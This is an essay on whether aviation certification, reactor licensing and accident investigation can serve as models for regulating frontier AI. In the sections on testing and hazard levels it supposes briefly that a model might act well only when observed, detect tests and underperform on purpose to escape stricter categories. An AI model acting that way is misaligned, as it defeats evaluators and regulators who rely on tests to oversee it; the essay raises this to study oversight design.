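# Is AI like aviation or nuclear power? Their safety regimes as models for regulating AI

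## What is being compared, and how to test an analogy

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence often take civil aviation and nuclear power as models. Both industries run machines that can kill many people at once. In both, public bodies approve equipment before it is used, inspect it while it runs and investigate its failures. On 3 October 2026, David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made the comparison in an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He argued that advanced AI needs safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. In his three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson had helped draft its preparedness framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous model capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models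 at a given time). The quotation in the title of Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) sums up his objection to the way OpenAI works.

OpenAI releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson objects that periodic failure is built into this method, and that the failures get bigger as the models get stronger. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese financial news site's account of his essay, a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training, but the run continued until somebody stopped it by hand two and a half hours later. A reactor's protection system, by contrast, inserts the control rods automatically when readings leave the permitted range. Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience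 of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. There was some evidence for this. That same week, the company shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). But the tests were OpenAI's own, and OpenAI decided what to do when a model failed them, whereas an airliner manufacturer also needs the government's agreement.

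Robinson's phrase "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" describes how a laboratory should operate, and a company could adopt that now without any new law. The headline of Chen (2026), *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, turns his essay into a call for regulation, though according to 华尔街见闻 he does think the pressure will have to come from outside the companies. He also wants a science of making sure that a model chooses safely when nobody is watching, developed before anyone builds much stronger systems. Neither aviation nor nuclear power can supply that science. Engineers who certify a wing, for example, don't have to consider whether it bends differently when unobserved.

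### Four agencies, and three things called "nuclear"

Four public bodies come up often in this debate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil flying in the United States. Before aircraft of a new design may carry passengers, the FAA must find that the design meets its safety rules, a step called type certification. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigates crashes and can recommend changes but cannot order them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American companies to build and run civilian reactors, and inspects the plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in many countries under its safeguards, the accounting and inspection measures for detecting material diverted to weapons.

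Two of these bodies are nuclear, and they do very different jobs. "Nuclear" can refer to weapons, including deterrence, the arms race and the Manhattan Project (the wartime American programme that built the first bombs). It can also refer to the safety of power plants, which is Robinson's subject, or to non-proliferation, the effort to stop weapons from spreading by controlling materials and technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found all of these in the academic literature, along with narrower meanings such as protecting nuclear facilities from hackers.

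Critics and proponents therefore often talk past each other. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the strategic value of AI comes in degrees. That is a fair objection to the weapons comparison, but it doesn't affect arguments about reactor safety. The article also objects that trained models are software, which companies have commercial reasons to spread widely. This is a problem for licensing as well as for non-proliferation, because the NRC licenses a plant at a known address, whereas a copied model can run anywhere with enough computing power. Even people who compare AI to nuclear weapons disagree about which part of the history to use. *Today’s AI Threat*, from the Stanford security centre CISAC, compares AI to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war, arguing that uncertain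 effects cascading through global systems are more likely than a single catastrophe.

Public debate has moved between the three meanings. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues proposed an international body for superintelligence modelled on the IAEA, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke in favour of such an agency. In Washington, the comparison soon shifted to weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, recalls that a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" a few months later. By 2026 the debate had turned to domestic regulation, and Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, had called for a US AI agency. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in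 *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, also argue that with AI, as with nuclear weapons, governing the technology at home is the harder and more urgent task and should come before international frameworks.

### The form of the argument

Most of these proposals rest on the same short argument, which compares a familiar case, the source (a reactor or an airliner), with a new case, the target (AI).

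1. The source has certain features, F.
2. A regime, R, works in the source because of F.
3. The target also has F.
4. So R should work in the target.

It can break in three places, and nuclear history, as Hatz reviews it, has an example of each.

The target may lack F. Nuclear safeguards apply to uranium and plutonium, which are physical, hard to make and radioactive. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, looked for an equivalent in AI and chose advanced chips, which are also physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. They concede that the match is partial. Chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would find them harder to detect. And once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), controlling chips becomes much less effective, a problem with no nuclear equivalent.

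The original case in an analogy may never have worked as people suppose. For example, some proposals would leave most safety research until just before powerful AI arrives and rely on secrecy to hold rivals off while researchers finish it. The Manhattan Project is a bad precedent for this because Soviet spies got through. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this history that even security on the level of Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory, would let key ideas leak, leaving competitors close behind and very little time for safety.

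R may also have worked for some other reason. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, attribute the Non-Proliferation Treaty less to its rules and inspections than to the conditions at the time. They argue that it became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further spread. An earlier American scheme for international control, the Baruch Plan, failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way of locking in the American lead. A treaty on AI with the same clauses but no shared interest would lack a condition that made the nuclear treaty possible.

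The second step of the argument matters most and usually gets the least attention. It makes a causal claim, signaled by "because", and there has been only one nuclear age from which to infer it. Hatz relays warnings from several historians of that age that nobody can rerun it with a different policy. Causal claims about aviation are easier to support, since regulators can compare many accidents across many designs and countries, whereas commercial reactors have had only a handful of severe ones.

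In an argument of this form, a disanalogy (a difference between source and target) weakens the conclusion only if it affects F. The fact that AI is code and an airliner is metal may matter a good deal to a regime that certifies a fixed design, but it matters much less to the practice of having outsiders investigate failures. Even if the analogy fails, R might still suit the target, but someone would have to give other reasons for it.

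Robinson's comparison partly passes this test. Defence in depth, the engineering term for using several layers of protection, prevents accidents when the layers fail independently, so that one mistake cannot disable them all. Robinson mostly describes human error, and there is no obvious reason why defence in depth should work less well against it in an AI laboratory than in a power plant. The alarm that nobody acted on for two and a half hours suggests that a layer was missing. The case is weaker for a model that behaves well only when observed. Such a model could get past the testing, the monitoring and the human reviewer for the same reason, and three layers that share a weakness give far less protection than three that fail independently.

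### How a comparison shapes the rules

A poor analogy can do harm before anyone has tested it. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI, from "organism" to "the new electricity", and described five points at which comparisons can steer the response to a technology. They can affect what inventors build, what scholars study, which problems reach the regulatory agenda, how policymakers frame their options, and how legislatures and courts treat the result.

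One of Maas's examples is AI as a "product". People who use that word are likely to turn to product-safety law, which Maas notes can miss risks that arise while a system is still in development. Robinson's incident was one such case, because it happened during training, before there was a product to sell. The reactor comparison accounts for these risks better because an operator's obligations cover running the plant as well as the electricity it supplies. Neither reactors nor aircraft appear among Maas's 55 comparisons. The list does include nuclear weapons, as a "critical strategic asset", alongside concerns about geopolitics, state races and proliferation.

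In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, metaphor had a small effect on opinion. People read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read "beast" leaned more towards law-and-order policies and those who read "virus" leaned more towards public-health measures, but most people in both groups preferred law and order. Maas's institutional cases are more dramatic and harder to interpret. The US military spoke of "cyberspace" as a domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space, and then gained a Cyber Command. The word may have helped, but a military that wanted responsibility for cyber operations also had good reason to choose it.

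Someone who wants strict rules can compare AI to a reactor, someone who wants light ones can compare it to a spreadsheet, and both can point to real similarities. A comparison chosen for the image it evokes can show that an outcome is possible, but it gives very little evidence of how likely that outcome is. To estimate the likelihood, one would need to list every technology that resembles AI in some stated respect, including the dull ones and those that turned out harmless, and count how often the outcome occurred, which few people who compare AI to reactors have done.

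Analogies are still worth using, though. Forecasts about AI that avoid explicit comparisons tend to extend a trend instead, and choosing that trend takes much the same judgement about what resembles what. An explicit comparison at least lets a critic see the assumed similarity and dispute it.

Gibbons does this for nuclear weapons. An American president can order a launch alone, and she sees a resemblance in the heads of frontier AI companies, whose individual decisions to release a model could eventually harm millions. She finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree; one can imagine a similar rule for releasing a model. But the comparison distorts how the harm comes about. A missile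 does its damage directly, while a released model does it through users who turn it to, say, cyber attacks or biological weapons. Nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to giving the public a powerful general tool. A regulator who treated a model's release like a missile launch would guard the decision to release and might neglect what users do afterwards.

### How far the defence of analogy reaches

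Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, gives the fullest reply to the critics. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the wider web for English-language work that drew on nuclear history or policy for lessons on governing AI, and kept 43 works. She sorted them by the problem they address: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic regulation are the newest and most optimistic, and they include aviation, medicines and finance as models alongside nuclear power.

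Her central finding is that writers use the nuclear comparison for several purposes that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike. They borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence, to describe how rivals behave. They draw warnings from it, and here the differences help, because it is useful to know when a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The comparison also widens the range of options people will discuss. In the 1940s serious officials proposed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international authority, which makes an equally drastic proposal for AI harder to dismiss.

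This is a convincing account of what the comparison is used for, but it is weaker evidence that the comparison leads to better policy, partly because of how Hatz chose the works. She left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and those that made no recommendations for AI. Writers who studied the nuclear record and found no lessons in it were therefore less likely to be included.

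Her reply also does not cover the proposals that matter most here. Hatz says that transferring a policy directly requires a close similarity, which these other purposes do not. Someone who suggests thinking about reactors before deciding can rely on her argument, but someone who proposes an NRC for AI has to show that the features that make the NRC effective are present in AI.

Much of the domestic literature falls between the two because it borrows a single mechanism rather than a whole institution. Akash Wasil and colleagues take from nuclear regulation the principle of "affirmative safety", under which the developer must show that certain risks stay below a threshold fixed in advance. Borrowing this principle requires less similarity between AI and nuclear power than copying a whole agency would. It still requires some, because a regulator can enforce a threshold only if somebody can measure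 the risk, which is a hard condition to meet for frontier AI. Other authors in Hatz's review point to the opacity of the models and to safety goals that may be ambiguous from the start.

### The same companies, four regulators

A legislature that wants to regulate the companies building frontier AI could compare them to reactor operators, banks, stockbrokers or drug makers. Robinson mentioned the financial system along with aircraft and reactors. A July 2026 proposal used stockbrokers as its model, specifically the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, and the government's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it. Drug makers must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell a new medicine, and Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell have examined whether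 that kind of approval would suit AI.

| AI companies as | Danger in view | Regulator to copy | What must hold for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operators | An accident at one site harms people far away | NRC: a licence for each facility, with inspection | The danger stays at a site that inspectors can visit |
| Banks | One firm's collapse brings down others | Bank supervisors: continuous examination, compulsory reserves | Examiners can measure the exposure, and money can cover the loss |
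| Stockbrokers | Firms mistreat their customers | FINRA: an industry body with government oversight | Firms gain from policing one another, and victims can complain |
| Drug makers | A product has harms that only trials reveal | FDA: proof of safety and benefit before sale | Trials predict what happens in general use |

Every row describes something true about AI companies, so resemblance alone cannot settle the choice, but the last column can narrow it. The stockbroker model looks the weakest for catastrophic risk. A cheated investor is a customer, knows roughly what has happened and can complain, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid may never have dealt with the company. FINRA also has the SEC behind it, which must approve its rules and can overrule it. A private AI body with no such agency above it would repeat the mistake of the copied treaty by reproducing the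 visible part of the arrangement without the part that made it work. For more ordinary harms, such as misleading customers about what a product can do, the same model looks quite sensible.

The bank comparison has a different weakness, which is that reserves absorb losses and so suit harms that money can repair. The drug comparison depends on whether a trial before release provides much evidence about a system that people will use for purposes nobody tested. The reactor comparison is strongest for training and internal use inside the laboratory, and gets weaker once the model's weights are elsewhere.

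The list omits some models, such as government ownership. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes running the companies' research like the national laboratories and their computing like a water or electricity utility. A legislature could also combine rows. Several of the proposals that Hatz reviewed combine functions from different bodies, and a country could license training sites as it does reactors and leave customer complaints to something like FINRA. Each borrowed piece would still depend on the condition given for it in the last column.

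## Approval before use: aircraft certification and reactor licensing

People who propose an FAA or an NRC for AI usually mean that a company should need the government's permission before it releases a model, or even before it trains one. But the two agencies follow a design for years before they decide whether to approve it, and much of the safety comes from what the company has to work out to get permission.

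### Certifying an aircraft

Type certification begins when the manufacturer applies and the FAA settles which regulations the design must meet. If the design has a novel feature that the regulations don't cover, the FAA writes "special conditions" for it. The two sides also agree on how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test.

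The manufacturer then does most of the analysis and testing. Its engineers work out what happens when each part fails. They load a wing to one and a half times the greatest force they expect in service, fire birds into engines and fly prototypes to the limits of the permitted speeds and weights. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own unreleased models, points out that even the test flights need the FAA's permission.

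If the design passes, the FAA issues a type certificate that includes operating limits. Each aircraft of that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate. For as long as the type flies, manufacturers and airlines report defects, and the FAA can order every owner to make a repair or can ground the whole fleet.

*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar approval process for frontier models, credits certification with the extraordinary safety record of American commercial aviation, which had seen two deaths since 2010 at more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, however, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Certification also deserves only part of the credit for the earlier record, because pilot training, air traffic control and crash investigation contributed too.

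### Licensing a reactor

A company that wants to build a reactor sends the NRC a safety analysis report describing the site, the plant and a set of accidents the plant must survive, such as a burst coolant pipe. NRC staff check the analysis, a separate committee of experts reviews it, and members of the public can contest it at a hearing. Under the older procedure, the company gets a construction permit and, years later, an operating licence. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for both together.

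A reactor's design must provide defence in depth. Metal cladding seals the fuel, a steel vessel holds the fuel and coolant, a containment building surrounds the vessel, and there is an evacuation plan in case all of these fail. Engineers then calculate how likely the protections are to fail together. If a plant loses outside power once in twenty years, its backup generators fail one time in a thousand, and its last means of cooling fails one time in a hundred, multiplying the three shows that the core would melt this way about once in two million years. The engineers add up the frequencies of all the routes to core damage they can think of, and the NRC compares the total with a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation.

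Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, the earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators, so failures that looked separate on paper had one cause. Safety problems had persisted even though the paperwork was in order, and *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear governance before the disaster.

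Once an American plant is running, at least two NRC inspectors work there full time. These resident inspectors walk the site, read the logs and watch the operators. The NRC reassigns them after some years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

### Making the developer prove it

In both industries the company bears the burden of proof. *Taking control* (2023) would extend this rule to all AI development above a certain amount of computing power and have government inspectors check the evidence. *Certified Safe* would require permission before training as well as before release. The company would have to describe the model, the timetable, the expected capabilities and the security measures. Such a rule would cover incidents during training, like the one Robinson described.

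*When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025) proposes regulating AI through an expert agency, the approach that worked for aircraft and reactors. It concedes that engineers can't directly analyse a deep-learning system, specify it or audit it against regulations, because its behaviour emerges from training rather than design. The agency would license developers, require disclosures about training data and modelling, and be able to intervene quickly. It would contain the risks of today's opaque models while researchers looked for designs whose safety they could prove. The paper also says effective governance will probably need formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. Nobody has yet written an adequate specification of "safe" for a frontier model, let alone the proof, so for now the proposal relies on the licence, the disclosures and the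 power to intervene.

In the meantime, a developer could submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a chatbot open to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm, using tests of dangerous capabilities and reports from outside experts who attacked the model as evidence. The scope of the case covers who has access and includes a margin for improvements from better tools and further training. Once the model improves beyond that margin, the developer must write a new case. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

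Safety cases spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics decided that following detailed product rules didn't make companies think about the safety of the whole system. Most practitioners believe safety cases work, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for this and that some engineers think they give false assurance. For AI, the argument that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous fails once the model can do it, and in 2024 nobody knew how to give reliable assurance about much more dangerous systems.

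### How much testing can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system failing at rate p would manage it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. One failure during the run raises the requirement to about 4.7/p.

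| Target | Failure-free testing needed | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | About 340,000 years for one aircraft |
| One failure of a component per 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | Four months for 100 components |
| One harmful answer per million queries | 3 million queries | A little over eight hours at 100 queries a second |
| One event with 1,000 or more deaths per ten million years | 30 million years | Impossible |

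*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that, under American guidance, failures that prevent an airliner from flying and landing safely should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight hour. Even a thousand aircraft flying around the clock would take more than three centuries to demonstrate that such failures are this rare.

Manufacturers get around the problem by understanding the design. If either of two independent systems can keep an aircraft flying, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Testing each system to the 100,000-hour standard takes months. The rest of the proof is an argument about how the systems fit together and why one event won't disable both.

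Running three million test queries is practical for the chatbot in the third row, but its target is loose. At one harmful answer per million, a service that answers a billion queries a day would still produce a thousand harmful answers in that time, which might be tolerable for rude replies but would be intolerable for usable instructions for a weapon.

The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use, and adversaries break that assumption. People who want a harmful answer from a model rephrase the question until something works and then share the wording, whereas the weather an aircraft meets is not chosen to make it fail. A model might therefore fail once in a million ordinary queries but nearly every time on one particular prompt. Nuclear regulators deal with attackers by specifying how strong an attacking force a plant must repel and then staging mock assaults.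 A similar exercise for AI, with skilled attackers given a fixed amount of time and money, would be informative but would not yield a failure rate for ordinary users.

The trials prove even less if the model can detect when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 99% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 30,000 of the three million trials are evidence about ordinary use, and the tester can claim only that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the target rate. If the model recognises every test, any number of trials without a failure is compatible with any failure rate in use. The tester may not be able to tell from the transcript which of these situations applies.

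Because AI risks are hard to estimate, Koessler and colleagues sensibly propose that society decide how much risk it accepts, use that figure to help choose which capabilities should trigger extra protection, and base day-to-day decisions mainly on those capabilities. This avoids false precision, but an AI licence would then certify something weaker than an aircraft certificate does.

### What exactly would the certificate cover?

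*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives four reasons why approval fits frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, and nobody can put sound probabilities on many of the harms. The risks may spread from one system or user to others, and many parties share the work of building, adapting and using a model.

The hardest problem for the aviation comparison is defining the product. A type certificate covers a particular design within stated limits of weight, speed and altitude. With AI, the regulator could certify the trained model, the chatbot with its instructions and filters, or the agent that a customer builds by connecting the model to email and a bank account. Each can behave differently, and the developer may change any of them soon after certification. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding can become misleading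 within days or weeks. They propose that findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

One reply is to certify particular uses. A hospital's system for reading X-rays has a definable task, a known group of patients and errors that doctors can count. Certifying uses is a good answer to harms that come from the use, but it does little about dangers that come from the underlying general model. Kierans and colleagues note that a tool for assessing job candidates may be high-risk because of what it does, while the model it runs on may pose wider risks before anyone has used it. Certifying uses also would not stop someone from seeking the general model's help with a cyberattack.

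Another reply is to examine a model as the FAA examines a pilot. Pilots are also general-purpose and opaque. The FAA requires training, flying hours, a medical examination and a test in the air, not an analysis of the pilot's brain, and airline pilots have regular checks after that. A regulator could likewise give a model limited permissions at first and widen them as its record grew.

This is the better of the two replies, but pilot examinations work partly because examiners understand how people behave. A pilot who lands well in a crosswind once will probably do so again, and long experience has shown how tiredness and panic affect performance. A model's abilities are more uneven, and all its copies share the same faults, so a second copy can't check the first as well as a co-pilot can check a pilot. Concealment can defeat the examination of pilots too. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot who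 had hidden his illness from his employer deliberately crashed an airliner, killing all 150 people on board.

### Machine learning inside the aircraft

The FAA has faced the opacity problem in aviation. For software, it accepts a standard, DO-178C, that calls for documentation linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, rather than asking manufacturers for a failure probability. An inspector can then ask why a given line of code is there. Neural networks can't be traced this way, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

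The FAA's roadmap for AI, published in 2024, separates "learned" systems from "learning" ones. Engineers train a learned system during design and then freeze it, so they test the same version that flies. A learning system continues to change in service, so the evidence used to certify it starts to go out of date from the first flight. The FAA treats learning systems as a separate problem that would need continuing assurance in operation. It plans to proceed in small steps, gaining experience with lower-risk uses before moving to critical ones. It also treats AI as a tool, with people accountable for the result.

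A frontier model is "learned" in the FAA's sense between updates, because its weights usually stay fixed while people use it. But an agent that keeps notes, acquires new tools and reads whatever it finds online can behave differently a month later even with the same weights. A regulator could borrow the FAA's distinction but would have to apply it to the whole system. The FAA's caution is also a warning, because even an agency with decades of experience and a narrow, well-defined task is still starting with the easier cases.

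### When the regulator gets it wrong

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a type certificate. In each crash, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor reported that the nose was too high. Allowing a single sensor to trigger the system broke the basic principle of defence in depth.

The FAA missed this partly because it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. During development Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful, and some of the FAA staff assessing the aircraft did not know. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the system. Kattel (2019), in *Do coders need a code of conduct?*, blamed the "slippery slope of self-regulation by industry". That is fair, but the FAA also relied on Boeing because the company had more engineers and knew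 the aircraft better, and an AI regulator would depend on developers for the same reasons. Congress tightened the FAA's control over delegated staff in 2020. The FAA's review was also narrower because the MAX was legally a modification of a 1960s design. AI developers release new versions every few months, and each could be submitted as a modest update to an approved model.

The opposite complaint is that approval stops useful things from being built. Blake Scholl, founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, claims that the NRC blocked all new nuclear power, but taken literally this is false, because the NRC has licensed several new reactors. In 2012 it licensed two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. The same year it licensed two in South Carolina, which their owners abandoned in 2017 after large cost overruns. Companies also obtained licences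 for several other reactors but never built them.

A weaker version of Scholl's claim is harder to dismiss. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered none for about three decades. Slower growth in demand and high interest rates were major causes, but so were changes to safety requirements that forced builders to redo finished work. NuScale spent about $500 million preparing one small reactor design for approval. The NRC also has an incentive to be cautious, because people blame a regulator for an accident but rarely for the pollution from a coal plant that a reactor would have replaced.

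The US government has since tried to speed up reactor licensing. In 2024 Congress cut some fees and directed the NRC not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily, and a 2025 executive order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. That is much shorter than the roughly four years Vogtle's licence took, but it would still be far too slow for AI. A model that waited 18 months would be obsolete by the time it was approved, and competitors abroad would have released several successors. An AI regulator would have to decide in weeks, which would make it more dependent on evidence prepared by the developer and so more exposed to the failure that undermined the MAX's certification.

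### What the United States has so far

The federal government already holds back some models. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models were under way. By August, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, Gold (2026) reported that the framework for these reviews was still secret on 6 October, and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes a lawsuit to obtain it. In type certification, manufacturers know the rules before the regulator decides whether to approve an aircraft. Here the rules are secret, so developers can't design to them and outsiders can't tell whether a refusal had anything to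 do with safety.

The White House accord of 29 September also has the order wrong. Reuters reported in December that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until a month later. In a hostile editorial, *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, Steinbock (2026) objects that nobody can enforce the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". The value of the audits will depend heavily on how much access the auditors get. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and at the lower ones auditors rely largely on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and in January 2026 the top two levels were not yet feasible.

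Two companies have given outside evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire; it can redact confidential material and ask for delays in publication. These evaluators may see as much as the NRC's resident inspectors do, but they are there because the companies invited them, while the inspectors work for an agency that can shut down the plant.

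The three major proposals before Congress in early December would all let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to type certification, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, much like resident inspectors, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, as summarised in her office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), would have required the largest developers to hire government-licensed verifiers. That would improve on Boeing's use of its own employees to check its aircraft, but the developer would still choose its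 verifier. The record in the states suggests that the milder bills are more likely to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that modest state laws close to existing industry practice had passed while the toughest had failed.

The most direct borrowing from nuclear safety is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short proposal from November with no named author or sponsor. It calls for federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and for independent testing of AI in high-risk military and intelligence work. It does not propose a licence for civilian models. Its central idea is a public scale of hazard levels, modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities, with compulsory safeguards for each level. Government agencies would have six months to define levels for weapons of mass destruction,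 cyberattacks and loss of control, and would test them against real incidents.

The Department of Energy can sort its facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far a release would spread, both of which engineers can work out before an accident. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training. This is easy to measure, but Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as an initial filter. Sorting models by what they can do would be better, but it would again depend on testing, and a model that recognised that it was being tested could underperform and be placed in a lower category.

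## Learning from failures: accident investigation and incident reporting

The 737 MAX had passed certification, and people outside Boeing understood what was wrong with it only after two crashes. Aviation has become safer largely because investigators explain such failures publicly and others act on their findings. Under proposals for an "NTSB for AI", investigators would explain AI failures publicly too, so that others could act on them.

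### How an NTSB investigation works

An airline must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident, and after certain events that hurt nobody, such as a fire in flight. It has to preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and its own records until investigators arrive.

An NTSB employee leads the team, but much of the expertise comes from "parties", including the organisations that built, flew or maintained the aircraft. The FAA is always a party, and the NTSB usually invites the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. The manufacturer knows the aircraft best but also has the most to lose. The NTSB therefore excludes lawyers and insurers, and lets the parties help gather facts but not write the analysis. In 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, Boeing discussed the case with reporters without permission, and the NTSB cut off its access to the investigation's files.

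After investigators gather the facts, the board's members vote on the probable cause. The U.S. Code gives the board's investigation priority over those of other federal agencies, but the FBI takes the lead if the Attorney General finds signs of a deliberate crime. The board must publish its report free of charge, and must explain the delay to Congress if the report takes more than two years. It also recommends changes. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it, but it can refuse them.

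The NTSB is separate from the FAA because the FAA approves aircraft designs, writes the rules and runs air traffic control, so it may be part of the cause of an accident. For the same reason, the Secretary of Transportation may not take part in deciding the probable cause.

Accident investigations aim to prevent future accidents, and the law keeps them separate from deciding who should pay damages. Under the U.S. Code, no part of a board report can be used as evidence in a suit for damages. If it could, a company's lawyers would have good reason to fight every finding. This protection doesn't cover the investigators' factual reports, which courts can admit. eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* distinguishes these from the board's report, which gives the probable cause. Bereaved families can still sue using the same facts, but they need their own experts to argue about the cause.

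### Near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

The FAA responded with a scheme for reporting near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025)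 cites the system as a model of confidential reporting.

Something similar to the TWA story happened in nuclear power. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer wanted to warn other plants, but no warning went out, and 18 months later the same sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island. The industry then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which plants share their mistakes in confidence.

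Plants must also report many events to the NRC within hours, even if no accident was close. In 2024 a Connecticut plant had to report that a secondary containment, a backup barrier against radioactive leaks, had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing was wrong with the reactor.

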